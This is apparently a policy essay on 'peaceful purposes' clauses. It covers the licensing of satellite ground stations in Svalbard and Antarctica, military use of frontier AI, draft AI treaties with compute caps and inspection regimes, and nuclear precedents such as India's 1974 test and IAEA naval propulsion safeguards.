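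The final rules, from April 2017, consist of one regulation for Svalbard and a matching one for Antarctica. *Tilsyn med satellittjordstasjoner på Svalbard og i Antarktis* (2026), a report by the Norwegian communications regulator Nkom, reproduces the two main bans. A station may not exchange data with a satellite that performs functions specifically for military purposes. It also may not exchange data with any satellite if the data will be available only for military purposes, or if the purpose is essentially military use of the data.

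The first ban depends on a satellite's function rather than its owner. The consultation paper explained that an armed force's satellite could qualify if it served weather forecasting, navigation or search and rescue, but a private company's satellite would not if it did military work. Stations may also help a military satellite in an emergency. Under the draft, they could send commands to save the satellite but could not download its sensor data.

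Data that a company later sells to an army were the hardest to regulate. The draft would have allowed stations to download only data that the owner offered freely or on commercial terms. The government accepted that armed forces widely use such data to plan and carry out operations, but argued that the link between the download and the military use is not close and immediate when anyone can get the data. The regulator could also have set a deadline for releasing the data, so that no army could benefit from seeing them first.

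*Space Power in the High North* (Sundlisaeter and Dyndal, 2025) reports that KSAT, Space Norway and several Norwegian agencies objected that the proposed controls could harm commercial and military interests. Under the adopted wording, use of the stations depends instead on the data's main purpose. A company that sells pictures to farmers, insurers and an army can therefore use the stations, unless it collects the pictures essentially for the army.

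The government's argument about exclusivity has some force, because every air force uses weather forecasts, and a ban on all data with military users would close the stations. But openly sold data can still cause harm, since a picture of a bridge can guide a missile even if a newspaper can buy the same picture. Sanctions or a company's own policy may also prevent one side in a war from buying the data.

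### Who gets a licence

In August 2022 Norway refused to let an American and a Turkish satellite use the Svalbard station. *US, Turkish Satellites Denied Access to Norway's Svalbard Station Over Military Purposes* (2022), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the authorities thought the data would serve mainly military purposes and that this was their first refusal in more than ten years. Frontier India's *Amid hidden militarization charges, Norway rejects Svalbard satellite station's military use* reports that the Turkish press had described the Turkish satellite, İMECE, as serving both civil and military users. Both applicants came from NATO countries, so the refusals are good evidence that Norway does not automatically approve its allies' requests.

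Norway also licensed KSAT to serve 42 satellites of Chang Guang Satellite Technology, a Chinese company with close ties to China's armed forces. The United States has sanctioned the company for supplying Russia's military industry. In Defence24's *NATO defence contractor will service Chinese military satellites*, the telecommunications analyst John Strand says it was "absurd" even to apply for the licence.

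Strand's objection is about security policy more than the treaties. Sanctions against an owner do not show what its satellites mainly do, and a regulator that refused every company with military ties would also have to refuse many Western ones. Still, the company's record is a reason to examine closely who buys its images.

### What the regulator can check

Each satellite needs its own licence. Stations with movable antennas send Nkom a daily record of where the antennas pointed, and software compares it with published satellite orbits. The comparison can show that an antenna followed a satellite other than the one its operator declared.

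In October 2025 Nkom inspected stations in Svalbard, including two Russian ones in the mining town of Barentsburg, and found nothing wrong at the Russian sites. It found three cases at SvalSat of antennas contacting satellites without a valid licence, and four more when it checked TrollSat's records in November. In April 2026 Nkom threatened to fine KSAT over contacts with five satellites, according to Defence24. KSAT said that Chang Guang's satellites were not involved. Contacting a satellite without a licence breaks Norwegian law but does not show that the satellite was military.

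The pointing records also do not show what the data contain. According to the consultation paper, stations pass the data to the data owners in encrypted form, and Norway has no legal basis for demanding the keys. Norway therefore has to judge the expected use when it grants the licence, and then check that the antennas contact only licensed satellites. The records will look the same if an army later becomes a company's main customer.

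Norway can apply this system to everyone in Svalbard, including Russians, because its sovereignty there is undisputed, but several countries do not recognize its claim in Antarctica. Norway's rules for Antarctica, as drafted, cover Norwegian operators but exempt a foreign station that another treaty party has authorized and supervises. China and Russia are therefore the main supervisors of their own antennas in Antarctica, though treaty inspectors visit occasionally.

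### The charges against Norway

In December 2024 the Russian Foreign Ministry cited Norwegian newspaper reports that Ukraine might be using data downloaded at SvalSat for military purposes. The ministry said Svalbard was becoming a testing range for dual-use technology, as Moe and Jørgensen record. On 14 March 2025 it raised the matter with Norway's ambassador and said dual-purpose facilities in Svalbard could support "combat operations on the territory of third countries". Its spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, has also said that SvalSat is technically equipped for dual-purpose work, according to The Barents Observer's *Moscow dissatisfied with Norwegian navy visit to Arctic archipelago*.

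Norway denied the March 2025 charge. A foreign ministry spokesperson quoted in Baird Maritime's *Russia accuses Norway of militarising Svalbard* said that Svalbard is part of Norway and of NATO, and that Norway "obviously" complies with the treaty. The Barents Observer reports that in August 2025 Russia again accused Norway of militarizing the islands. The Norwegian journalist Bård Wormdal has made similar claims about Svalbard and Troll.

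Much of the documented use is civilian. The American weather agency NOAA has bought ground services from KSAT since 2005, and its contract covers both Svalbard and Troll, according to FinancialReports. KSAT also operates three satellites, launched in 2025, that detect ships for the Norwegian armed forces, coastal administration, fisheries directorate and customs. MarineLink's *Kongsberg to Add Three More Satellites to Maritime Surveillance Network* (2026) describes the system. The ship-detection data may not pass through Svalbard, because KSAT has stations elsewhere, including on the Norwegian mainland, where Article 9 does not apply.

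The charge about Ukraine is plausible but unproven. Ukraine's forces buy commercial satellite pictures, and SvalSat serves commercial imaging satellites, so some of those pictures may have come through Svalbard. This would be lawful under Norway's licensing rules if the company had many other customers, but its legality under Article 9 is less clear. If an army ordered a picture to choose a target and SvalSat downloaded it for that order, the download would come close to an activity "for the purpose of waging war", which Norway accepts the article forbids. Russia has little moral standing to complain, because it started the war in which Ukraine is defending itself, but that does not change the treaty's wording.

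### The charges against China, and a question for everyone

BeiDou is China's satellite navigation system, an alternative to the American GPS. A reference station for such a system stands at a precisely known point and compares that position with the one calculated from the satellites' signals. Operators use the difference to correct errors in the system, and the corrections help both fishing boats and guided missiles.

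The US Defense Department said in 2022 that four Chinese stations in Antarctica can work as BeiDou reference stations. It judged that China's use of dual-use technology and research there was probably meant, at least in part, to strengthen its armed forces. In 2023 the Washington think tank CSIS warned that a ground station at Qinling, China's newest Antarctic station, might collect signals intelligence from Australia and New Zealand, and data from rockets launched in both countries. The Soufan Center's *A Geopolitical Blindspot* (2026) summarizes both assessments.

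China says that its stations are for research and comply with the Antarctic Treaty, and satellite pictures do not contradict this. CSIS's *China Makes Progress on Its Fifth Antarctic Research Station* shows construction at Qinling in an area that Chinese planning documents set aside for research and satellite antennas. The paper adds that such antennas can have military and intelligence uses, but neither it nor the planning documents show that anyone has used Qinling to spy.

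Australian analysts disagree about how serious the danger is. According to an assessment from the Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, Antarctic stations would probably add little to what China can already observe in the region. The assessment also discusses the fear that a Chinese telescope at Kunlun station, high on the ice sheet, could help target American satellites. Kunlun depended on Australian scientific equipment for electricity and communications in winter, which would be unusual for a secret targeting system.

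Russia has stations in Antarctica that improve the accuracy of GLONASS, its own navigation system, which its armed forces use. The United States has satellite antennas and GPS receivers at McMurdo, and the US military runs GPS. If supporting a navigation system with military users breaches Article I of the Antarctic Treaty, Russia and the United States face the same objection as China. If it does not, the United States needs evidence of something more to support its complaint about BeiDou, such as a receiver that serves only China's armed forces.

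The three governments all defend such equipment by pointing to its scientific or civilian use. This defence is usually true, but it is incomplete because equipment with a civilian use can also have a military one.

### Three tests for one antenna

Suppose a single dish at Troll receives images from a company's satellites. The company sells the images to a fisheries agency, insurers and an army at war.

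A test based on the type of antenna would be easy to apply, but the dish would pass even if the army were its only customer, because the equipment would look the same.

Ownership is also fairly easy to check, once it is settled whether the test applies to the owner of the dish or of the satellite. Under this test, TrollSat would be suspect even when collecting weather data for NOAA, because a defence contractor owns half of KSAT. A private company working entirely for an army would pass. The test fits badly with Article I, which lets armed forces use their own equipment for peaceful work.

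The Antarctic Treaty's word "peaceful" and the Svalbard Treaty's word "warlike" both describe purposes, so only the use of the data matches what the treaties regulate. But it is hard to decide whose purpose counts when the company wants to sell pictures, the station's operator wants to sell antenna time, and the army wants to find targets.

Norway looks at the main purpose of the data. This is practical for licensing, but it can miss the most serious cases. An army might account for 5 per cent of a company's sales and still order a picture of a bridge tonight so that it can attack the bridge tomorrow. The consultation paper's idea of a "close and immediate" link would deal with this better if Norway applied it to each order as well as to the company's whole business. The army's order for the bridge picture would then fail the test, but if the army bought a picture from the company's archive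 a year later, that would not make the original download unlawful.

This test would need evidence that a ground station does not normally have, because the station receives encrypted data and may not know who ordered it. Norway could require companies to declare military orders as a condition of their licences, but it would still depend largely on their honesty, and some customers would move to stations that require less disclosure.

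### Relay satellites and other stations

A satellite can pass its data to a relay satellite, which sends them down to a ground station in the owner's own country, so it does not always need a polar antenna. The Lowy assessment argues that relay satellites and new stations elsewhere are making Antarctica less important for space systems. China has gained BeiDou stations in Africa and South America, so BeiDou's accuracy in the southern hemisphere depends less on its Antarctic stations. China's ocean-observation satellites could probably send their data home by relay too.

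KSAT itself is preparing for this change. In February 2026 KSAT announced a demonstration mission, Hyperion, to relay data between satellites in orbit.

Other evidence suggests that the polar stations will remain important for years. In 2025 the governor of Svalbard asked for comments on an application to enlarge SvalSat (Sysselmesteren, *Høring konsekvensutredning og søknad om virksomhet utvidelse av Svalbard satellittstasjon SvalSat*). According to OSW, a Warsaw research centre, China's research facilities in Antarctica play an important role in its rivalry with the United States in space (*Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent*, 2026). Many satellites already in orbit also lack the equipment to use a relay, so their owners will depend on ground antennas until they replace the satellites.

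Armed forces have the strongest reasons to switch to relay satellites, which avoid both the wait to pass over a ground station and the foreign regulator who licenses it. Data relayed between satellites and received in China or the United States never pass through a station in Antarctica or Svalbard, so the restrictions on those two places would not apply, even if an army used the data to choose its targets.

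## Military use in AI agreements and drafts, 2023–2026

Armed forces that buy satellite images increasingly use AI to analyze them. Some of this work now uses frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which private companies build mainly for civilian customers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four of these companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that the department was using the company's model, Claude, for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations.

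The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces had used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and again during the strikes on Iran that began in late February, partly to help identify targets. Outsiders cannot tell how far commanders relied on Claude. Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an openly available Meta model for military intelligence work, and that army tenders in 2025 mentioned models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

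Most of these uses look like office work. The same model can summarize intercepted messages for an air force and contracts for a law firm without modification.

### What became of the companies' own limits

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses. This was close to a non-military reading of "peaceful purposes", since it excluded an army's administrative work as well as its targeting. OpenAI removed the phrase that month but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. It said it wanted to allow some national security work, such as cybersecurity projects with the Pentagon's research agency. In December 2024 it agreed to work with the defence company Anduril on systems that stop drones, which it said would protect American personnel. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons.

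Anthropic was willing to supply the military, but it wanted its contract with the Defense Department to ban the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. The department asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would label it a supply chain risk. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department the same day. It accepted the wording on lawful purposes but said that its terms ruled out the same two uses.

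Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation made under another law.

The department's phrase is similar to the non-aggressive reading of "peaceful", because both permit whatever existing law permits. Anthropic replied that existing law did not yet cover what AI makes possible, so it wanted the two uses named. Its bans were much clearer than OpenAI's old policy, but a supplier's ban binds only its own customers, and the department had another supplier within hours. Companies that release their models openly have even less control. The Chinese researchers adapted Meta's model even though its licence prohibited military use.

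### A cap that covers soldiers and civilians alike

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposes to limit AI by the computation used to train it, measured in floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. Governments would prohibit the "civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems trained with more than 10^24 operations. A separate paragraph would ban human-level AI and superintelligence, again "for civilian or military purposes". Any developer or user of systems trained with between 10^21 operations and the cap would have to follow safeguards such as outside audits.

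This draft has no peaceful purposes clause, but its cap would still bind armed forces because, like the Antarctic ban on nuclear explosions, it applies whatever the purpose. The ban on possession and use does not exempt existing models, so a defence ministry would have to give up every model above the cap, including those it now buys from frontier companies. It could still build a targeting system below the cap if it followed the safeguards.

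Article IX obliges the parties to negotiate in good faith on ending "an artificial intelligence arms race", a phrase the draft does not define. The wording follows a promise in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The similar promise in the Seabed Treaty has produced no agreement.

### The 2025 draft and its inspectors

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much longer text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. Their draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. To keep AI well short of that, Article IV bans new training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of older models above 10^23. Each government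 promises not to conduct such runs or allow "any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so.

The article's wording covers armed forces without naming them, and the draft contains no military exemption. It restricts existing models less than Miotti's does. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the cap by mid-2025 and thought it impractical to recall those that developers had released openly. Governments and companies could therefore keep running old models, and an air force could use one to suggest bombing targets without breaking the agreement.

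New military models would be harder to build. Any training run above 10^22 operations needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and the government must report all the training code and data. A Chinese inspector could therefore refuse to let the Pentagon train a model on classified pictures using 10^23 operations. The draft protects secrets by supervising and logging access to the data, but its technical body must also pass everything it receives to the American and Chinese governments. It seems unlikely that either army would accept this for a weapons project.

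Smaller training runs would be free of oversight. By the paper's calculation, 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, need roughly a week to perform 10^22 operations. That may be enough to train a narrow military model, such as one that recognizes vehicles. The draft also leaves research on specific applications unrestricted if the research does not advance general abilities. The draft's examples are civilian, but research on a system that only steers a drone would seem to qualify.

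### Lighter inspection for military sites

Instead of an exemption, Article VII lets inspectors treat data centres differently according to their "sensitivity as relevant to national security". Sensitive sites might have more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. According to the commentary, armies and intelligence agencies may not want their computers monitored, but somebody must still check that they are not training dangerous AI. The commentary concedes that other parties might find unequal treatment unfair.

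This is a sensible compromise if the automated monitoring works. According to the commentary, present chips are probably not secure enough for remote checks, so inspectors would at first need continuous physical access or the chips would have to be off. Until the monitoring technology exists, the owner of a military data centre would either get lighter inspection without the technology that justifies it or have to admit foreign inspectors.

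A government that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection within 24 hours, but the Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus. The council's first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own bases. Both could still monitor by satellite, and the draft copies a promise from the 1972 missile agreements not to interfere with national technical means of verification. Satellites are good at finding large data centres, which need big power lines and give off heat, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an old one.

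*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online by If Anyone Builds It as a companion to a book on the same danger, handles these points differently. Its 15-member council approves challenge inspections by majority, so a great power could not block an inspection of its base with its vote alone. Its agency would keep information about declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation. Generals would probably prefer this confidentiality rule for their code and data, but the consensus rule for inspections of their bases.

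### Why the drafters left out "peaceful"

Scher and colleagues modelled their preamble on that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which says that the benefits of nuclear technology should be available to all parties "for peaceful purposes". Their version omits that phrase and refers instead to preserving "access to the benefits of artificial intelligence systems even while avoiding dangers". The word "peaceful" appears only in their commentary, where it describes nuclear treaties.

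The change fits their purpose. Their main fear is that people will lose control of an AI, and that danger depends on how much the AI has been trained, regardless of whether the customer is a hospital or an army.

Article XII of the draft also authorizes "Protective Actions" as a last resort against anyone developing superintelligence. These include "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware". The article cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and says that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. Parties agree not to treat an action that meets the article's conditions as aggression. That promise could reduce the danger of retaliation between them, but it cannot bind a country that never signed. The Charter also prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. Even governments that accept self-defence before an armed attack might not extend it to a strike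 on a data centre that may one day produce a dangerous model.

Limits on particular uses appear only in an appendix, which sketches how the two governments might work up to a full agreement. They would begin with a joint declaration to avoid using AI "for certain prohibited purposes", which the appendix does not specify. They would also promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. Scher and colleagues call this pathway hypothetical and do not recommend it as such.

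*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a cap on training like the one above, signed by China and the NATO countries, and discusses when the cap should end. It does not draft a treaty. It lists military AI among several risks that governments might want to reduce, but the conditions it recommends for relaxing the cap concern AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval, with no separate condition on military rivalry.

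The paper's withdrawal rule does allow for strategic fears. After extraordinary events, a party could leave on four months' notice, compared with twelve in the 2025 draft. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up, and bases the four months on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. The short notice would make it easier for a defence ministry to accept the cap, but also easier to leave the agreement once the ministry became worried about a rival.

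### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Governments have agreed on much less than a peaceful purposes clause. In November 2024, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Lima that people, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* calls this the first such agreement between the two countries, reached after China had resisted nuclear talks for months.

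Trump and Xi discussed AI more generally at their summit in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the White House fact sheet that followed. The two governments would hold a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with a meeting by November, and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The article describes no limits on military use.

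Trump and Xi also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump uses the term for AI in general, while the 2025 draft uses "superintelligence" only for a machine that could destroy humanity. A joint promise about "super intelligence" might therefore cover every chatbot or no existing system, depending on which meaning the negotiators adopted.

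The military understanding came after the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC about it and counted it among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In the fullest quotation, he said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*).

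The first statement covers any military decision, down to the route of a supply truck, while the second covers only major actions and leaves each army to decide what is major. "Involved" is also weaker than the words used about Lima, where humans were to make the decision. An officer who approves a machine's list of fifty targets in ten minutes is involved, and a commander who switches on a missile defence system and lets it choose when to fire arguably is too.

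The only public evidence for the understanding is one American official's description in an interview. A week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Without an agreed text, observers cannot compare the Chinese and American versions, and the two armies may have different promises in mind. The understanding still has some value because each government can now ask the other what its rules are. But it accepts that armies will use AI and restricts only how they use it in decisions.

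### "Peaceful uses" as a claim to technology

Civilian AI instruments mostly exclude military uses. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defence, the EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, and the UN General Assembly's two AI resolutions of early and mid-2024 cover only the "non-military domain". The phrase "non-military domain" avoids the dispute over what "peaceful" means. It limits a text's scope and imposes no duties outside that scope.

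In December 2024 the General Assembly addressed military use in a separate resolution proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea. It affirmed that international law, including the UN Charter and the laws of war, applies to military AI. Under this approach, an army may use AI for anything it could lawfully do without it, which is again close to the non-aggressive reading.

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that AI should serve peace and development. It asks countries, especially major ones, to be prudent and responsible about developing and using AI for military purposes, but not to stop. The phrase "peaceful uses" appears instead in the title of a 2021 General Assembly resolution that China sponsored on international cooperation and security. That resolution covers technology generally and objects to undue export restrictions on developing countries. China has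 a direct interest in opposing such restrictions because the United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also uses "peaceful" to support a claim to receive technology, but under that treaty inspectors check that the recipient does not turn the technology into weapons. The Chinese resolution makes the same kind of claim but sets up no inspections, so a supplier that sold chips for a peaceful use would have to rely on the buyer's assurance.

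## What a peaceful purposes clause would do to military AI

Suppose a treaty contained the sentence "Frontier AI shall be used for peaceful purposes only." The wording follows the opening of the Antarctic Treaty. The AI treaty drafts of 2023 and 2025 do not contain the word "peaceful", so there is no practice under such a clause to study. The predictions below are therefore inferences from older treaties.

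Five military activities are useful for testing what a peaceful purposes clause would do: translating documents for a defence ministry, analyzing satellite images, choosing targets, finding software flaws to attack, and training a new model in a military data centre. Armed forces already use frontier models for some of this work.

### Four ways to write the rule

The bare clause consists of the sentence above and nothing else.

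A non-military clause would copy more of the Antarctic Treaty's Article I. It would add a ban on "measures of a military nature" and let military personnel use frontier AI for science or any other peaceful purpose.

A specific ban would drop the word "peaceful" and name a forbidden act, such as using frontier AI to choose targets for attack.

A diversion rule would be modeled on nuclear trade. Governments would place certain chips and models under an international agency's supervision and promise not to divert them to building or aiming weapons. Governments could still withdraw them for other military work after notifying the agency.

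| Activity | Bare clause | Non-military clause with exemption for personnel | Ban on choosing targets | Rule against diversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating for a defence ministry | Lawful if "peaceful" means non-aggressive; otherwise depends on the document | Lawful for medical or relief work, unlawful for war plans | Lawful | Lawful after notice |
| Analyzing satellite images | Lawful if non-aggressive; otherwise depends on who wants the analysis and why | Lawful for mapping floods, unlawful for tracking an army | Lawful until the analysis becomes a choice of targets | Lawful after notice, unless it helps to aim weapons |
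| Choosing targets | Lawful in self-defence if non-aggressive; unlawful if non-military | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful on supervised equipment, otherwise not covered |
| Finding software flaws to attack | Mostly lawful if non-aggressive; unlawful if non-military | Unlawful | Lawful | Depends on whether attack software is a weapon |
| Training in a military data centre | Unclear, because training may not be "use" | Depends on what the model is for | Lawful | Not covered if the chips were never supervised |

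### Why the same task gets different answers

If "peaceful" means non-aggressive, the clause would allow nearly all military use of AI for translation. If it means non-military, an army could use AI to translate a leaflet about flood evacuation but not a captured battle plan. The exemption for military personnel would let an army hospital use AI to summarize patient records, but would not let a supply unit use it to plan ammunition deliveries. The exemption works in Antarctica because soldiers go there mostly to support scientists. A defence ministry's work is mostly military, so the exemption would cover only a small part of it.

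The word "military" also needs a definition. Some countries use their armed forces for policing, border control and disaster relief, while others confine them to the battlefield (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*). If the treaty defined "military" by who does the work, a country that assigns border patrol to its army could not use frontier AI for it, while a neighbour with a civilian border force could. A definition based on the task would avoid this.

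A model that counts flooded houses in a satellite image can also count tanks, so the purpose of the analysis depends on who ordered it, as with the satellite antennas in Svalbard and Antarctica. The specific ban on choosing targets avoids this problem, but it can be unclear what counts as choosing. Labelling every vehicle in a picture does not, but ranking the vehicles by their value to an attacker arguably does, even if an officer approves the list. An army could ask for the ranking and call it intelligence. The drafters could ban "recommending" targets too, but that would also cover many ordinary intelligence tools.

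Under the non-aggressive reading, an army resisting an invasion may use the model to choose targets, and the invader may not. This rule is clear in law but of little use in a war, because both governments would say they were defending themselves, and so both armies would use the model.

A peaceful purposes clause would be harder to apply to software flaws because a bank's security team and a military cyber unit can run the same search and find the same flaw. The bank then tells the software's maker, while the cyber unit may keep the flaw secret for an attack. Under the non-aggressive reading, a secret store of flaws is lawful preparation, like a store of missiles. Under the non-military reading it is unlawful, but the government can say it was testing its own networks, which often run the same software. A duty to report flaws to the maker within a fixed time would be easier to apply than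 a test of purpose, though intelligence agencies would resist it.

The borrowed wording may not cover the last activity. Building or testing something in Antarctica is a use of Antarctica, but training a model is making frontier AI, which is not obviously a use of it. An army could therefore train a model to choose targets and deny any breach until it used the model. Adding "developed" before "used" would fix this.

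### India's "peaceful" explosion

The diversion rule grew out of a dispute about the word "peaceful". Canada supplied India with a research reactor called CIRUS, which began operating in 1960. The agreement required that the reactor and its products be "employed for peaceful purposes only", as Abraham and Ramana quote it. The United States agreed in 1956 to supply the reactor's heavy water, also for peaceful purposes. The reactor produced plutonium, which can be used to make a bomb. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, describes the safeguards in the Canadian agreement as minimal.

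The United States noticed the gap and told India in 1970 that it would not accept the use of CIRUS plutonium in nuclear explosives as peaceful, whatever the explosives were for. But according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*, senior Indian nuclear officials insisted that they were free to use plutonium from their reactors for a peaceful nuclear explosion.

On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device underground at Pokharan, using plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. Fischer, in *History of the IAEA*, quotes India's stated interest in "possible uses of nuclear explosives in mining and earth moving operations". The same day, the American diplomat Schneider (1974) reviewed Indian officials' public statements on nuclear policy in *Indian Nuclear Explosion* and wrote, "We find no dissimulation here." The officials had spoken of studying such explosives without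 saying what India would do.

India had some basis for its reading. Its promises did not mention explosives, and the United States had hoped in 1959 that peaceful nuclear explosions would be useful. In June 1975, after the test, the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) even set up an advisory group on "nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes" (United Nations, 1975). But India had known the American view for four years when it carried out the test. Abraham and Ramana also note that there is no inherent technical difference between setting off a "peaceful" nuclear explosion and testing a weapon.

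The suppliers cared about that knowledge, but a rule based on purpose did not protect it. Canada said India had broken the reactor agreement, and India denied it. When Pakistan raised the matter at the IAEA Board, every governor who spoke except India's expressed concern, but nobody suggested that the Board condemn the nuclear test.

### What the suppliers changed

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, had already avoided this problem for its members. It prohibits states without nuclear weapons from acquiring "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", so calling a device peaceful does not exempt it. The Antarctic negotiators had used the same solution in 1959. But India was not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors did not supervise CIRUS.

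Exporters therefore changed their terms of sale. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in late 1974 to form a Nuclear Suppliers' Group, and about fifteen governments first met in London in 1975. According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*, France worried about the politics of restricting exports and joined after the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, gave it assurances. The group's first guidelines aimed to keep goods sold for peaceful purposes out of nuclear explosives and uninspected facilities, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *What are the NSG Guidelines?*. A related set of guidelines, described by the IAEA, requires buyers to promise not to use the goods in explosives, accept safeguards, and impose the same conditions on any resale.

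These terms still let a country run its power stations on supervised imports and save its own uranium for bombs. An American law of 1978 made most nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons conditional on IAEA safeguards over all of the buyer's nuclear material. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, the suppliers' group adopted a similar condition for significant new exports in 1992 and 1993, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

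At a review conference in 1980, many developing countries criticized the suppliers' guidelines, and some argued that the restrictions conflicted with their treaty right to nuclear technology for peaceful uses. The word "peaceful" had helped persuade these countries to accept the treaty, and they now cited it to oppose the suppliers' restrictions.

### Why submarines stayed outside

The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans nuclear explosives but not other military uses, and it requires safeguards only on material in "peaceful nuclear activities". A submarine reactor is military but is not an explosive, so neither rule stops a navy from having one. Mayhew (2023), in *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards*, reports that when governments wrote the model safeguards agreement in 1970 and 1971, a first draft would have required the IAEA Board to approve the removal of submarine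 fuel from safeguards. Governments objected that no country should be able to block a use the treaty allowed merely because it disliked that use.

Paragraph 14 of the model agreement sets out the procedure instead. *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, 2017) explains that the government must tell the agency about the activity, promise not to make explosives with the material, agree on how long safeguards will stop, and report the total quantity of material. The agency does not approve the military activity or learn its secrets. If the government promised in an earlier agreement under IAEA safeguards to use the material only peacefully, that promise still binds it, so a supplier can impose a stricter rule than the treaty does.

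Governments disagree on whether a nuclear submarine is peaceful. The title of paragraph 14 refers to "non-peaceful activities". But Brazil was planning to build a nuclear submarine in 1991, when it and Argentina agreed to use nuclear energy exclusively for peaceful purposes. In the same agreement, they declared that "propulsion is a peaceful application of nuclear energy", even in submarines.

Nobody has yet completed the procedure. Canada looked into it in the late 1980s and then gave up its submarine plans. Australia is now negotiating an arrangement for the submarines it will acquire under AUKUS, its partnership with Britain and the United States. In a text circulated by the IAEA, critics object that the plan would move large amounts of weapon-grade uranium, outside safeguards, to a state without nuclear weapons. The partners replied in the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's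 *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) that the treaty's drafters had foreseen naval propulsion and that Australia would accept strong verification. The partners are right about the treaty's text, but the critics have a fair point that an untested exemption for material of this kind could set a bad precedent.

### From uranium to chips and models

For AI, the diversion rule would work best on chips. Like uranium, they are physical objects that inspectors can count, and only a few companies make them. But the same chip can do work for a hospital and then for an air force without being moved, so inspectors would have to account for computing time as well as hardware.

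A model is much harder to supervise than plutonium. An inventory can show that someone has taken plutonium from a store, but it can't show that someone has copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because the original is still there.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is fairly optimistic about checking one activity, training large models on thousands of specialized chips. Baker's approach uses monitoring mechanisms built onto the chips, and depends on engineers finding affordable ways to check them without exposing the owner's data. Early nuclear safeguards concentrated on sites that governments declared, and repeatedly missed secret ones. A chip agency that visited only registered data centres would probably repeat that mistake.

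India's case suggests that suppliers should name the forbidden acts before delivery. A government that bought chips for "peaceful" use could train a model to find software flaws and say that it wanted to protect its own hospitals. The seller might reply that the government could use the same model to attack other countries' hospitals. If the contract did not mention such models, the two would be arguing over what "peaceful" meant after the chips had been delivered, as India and the United States were over nuclear supplies in 1970.

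The submarine procedure is a more detailed precedent. When governments wrote the model safeguards agreement, they accepted that enriching uranium is not inherently military, so it stays under safeguards even if the product will fuel a warship. Fischer explains that this prevents a state from running a complete military fuel chain out of inspectors' sight. An AI treaty could keep all large training runs under supervision and let armies withdraw only the finished models for translation or image analysis. This rule would be weaker for AI because an army might need only new instructions to turn an image-analysis model into one that picks targets, whereas turning submarine fuel into a bomb would take further industrial work.

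### A rule for one laboratory

A rule covering a single institution would be much easier to apply. Under its 1953 convention, CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. The ban on military work binds the laboratory but not its member states, which include two nuclear powers, Britain and France. Both can run weapons laboratories while paying for CERN, and their weapons scientists can read what CERN publishes.

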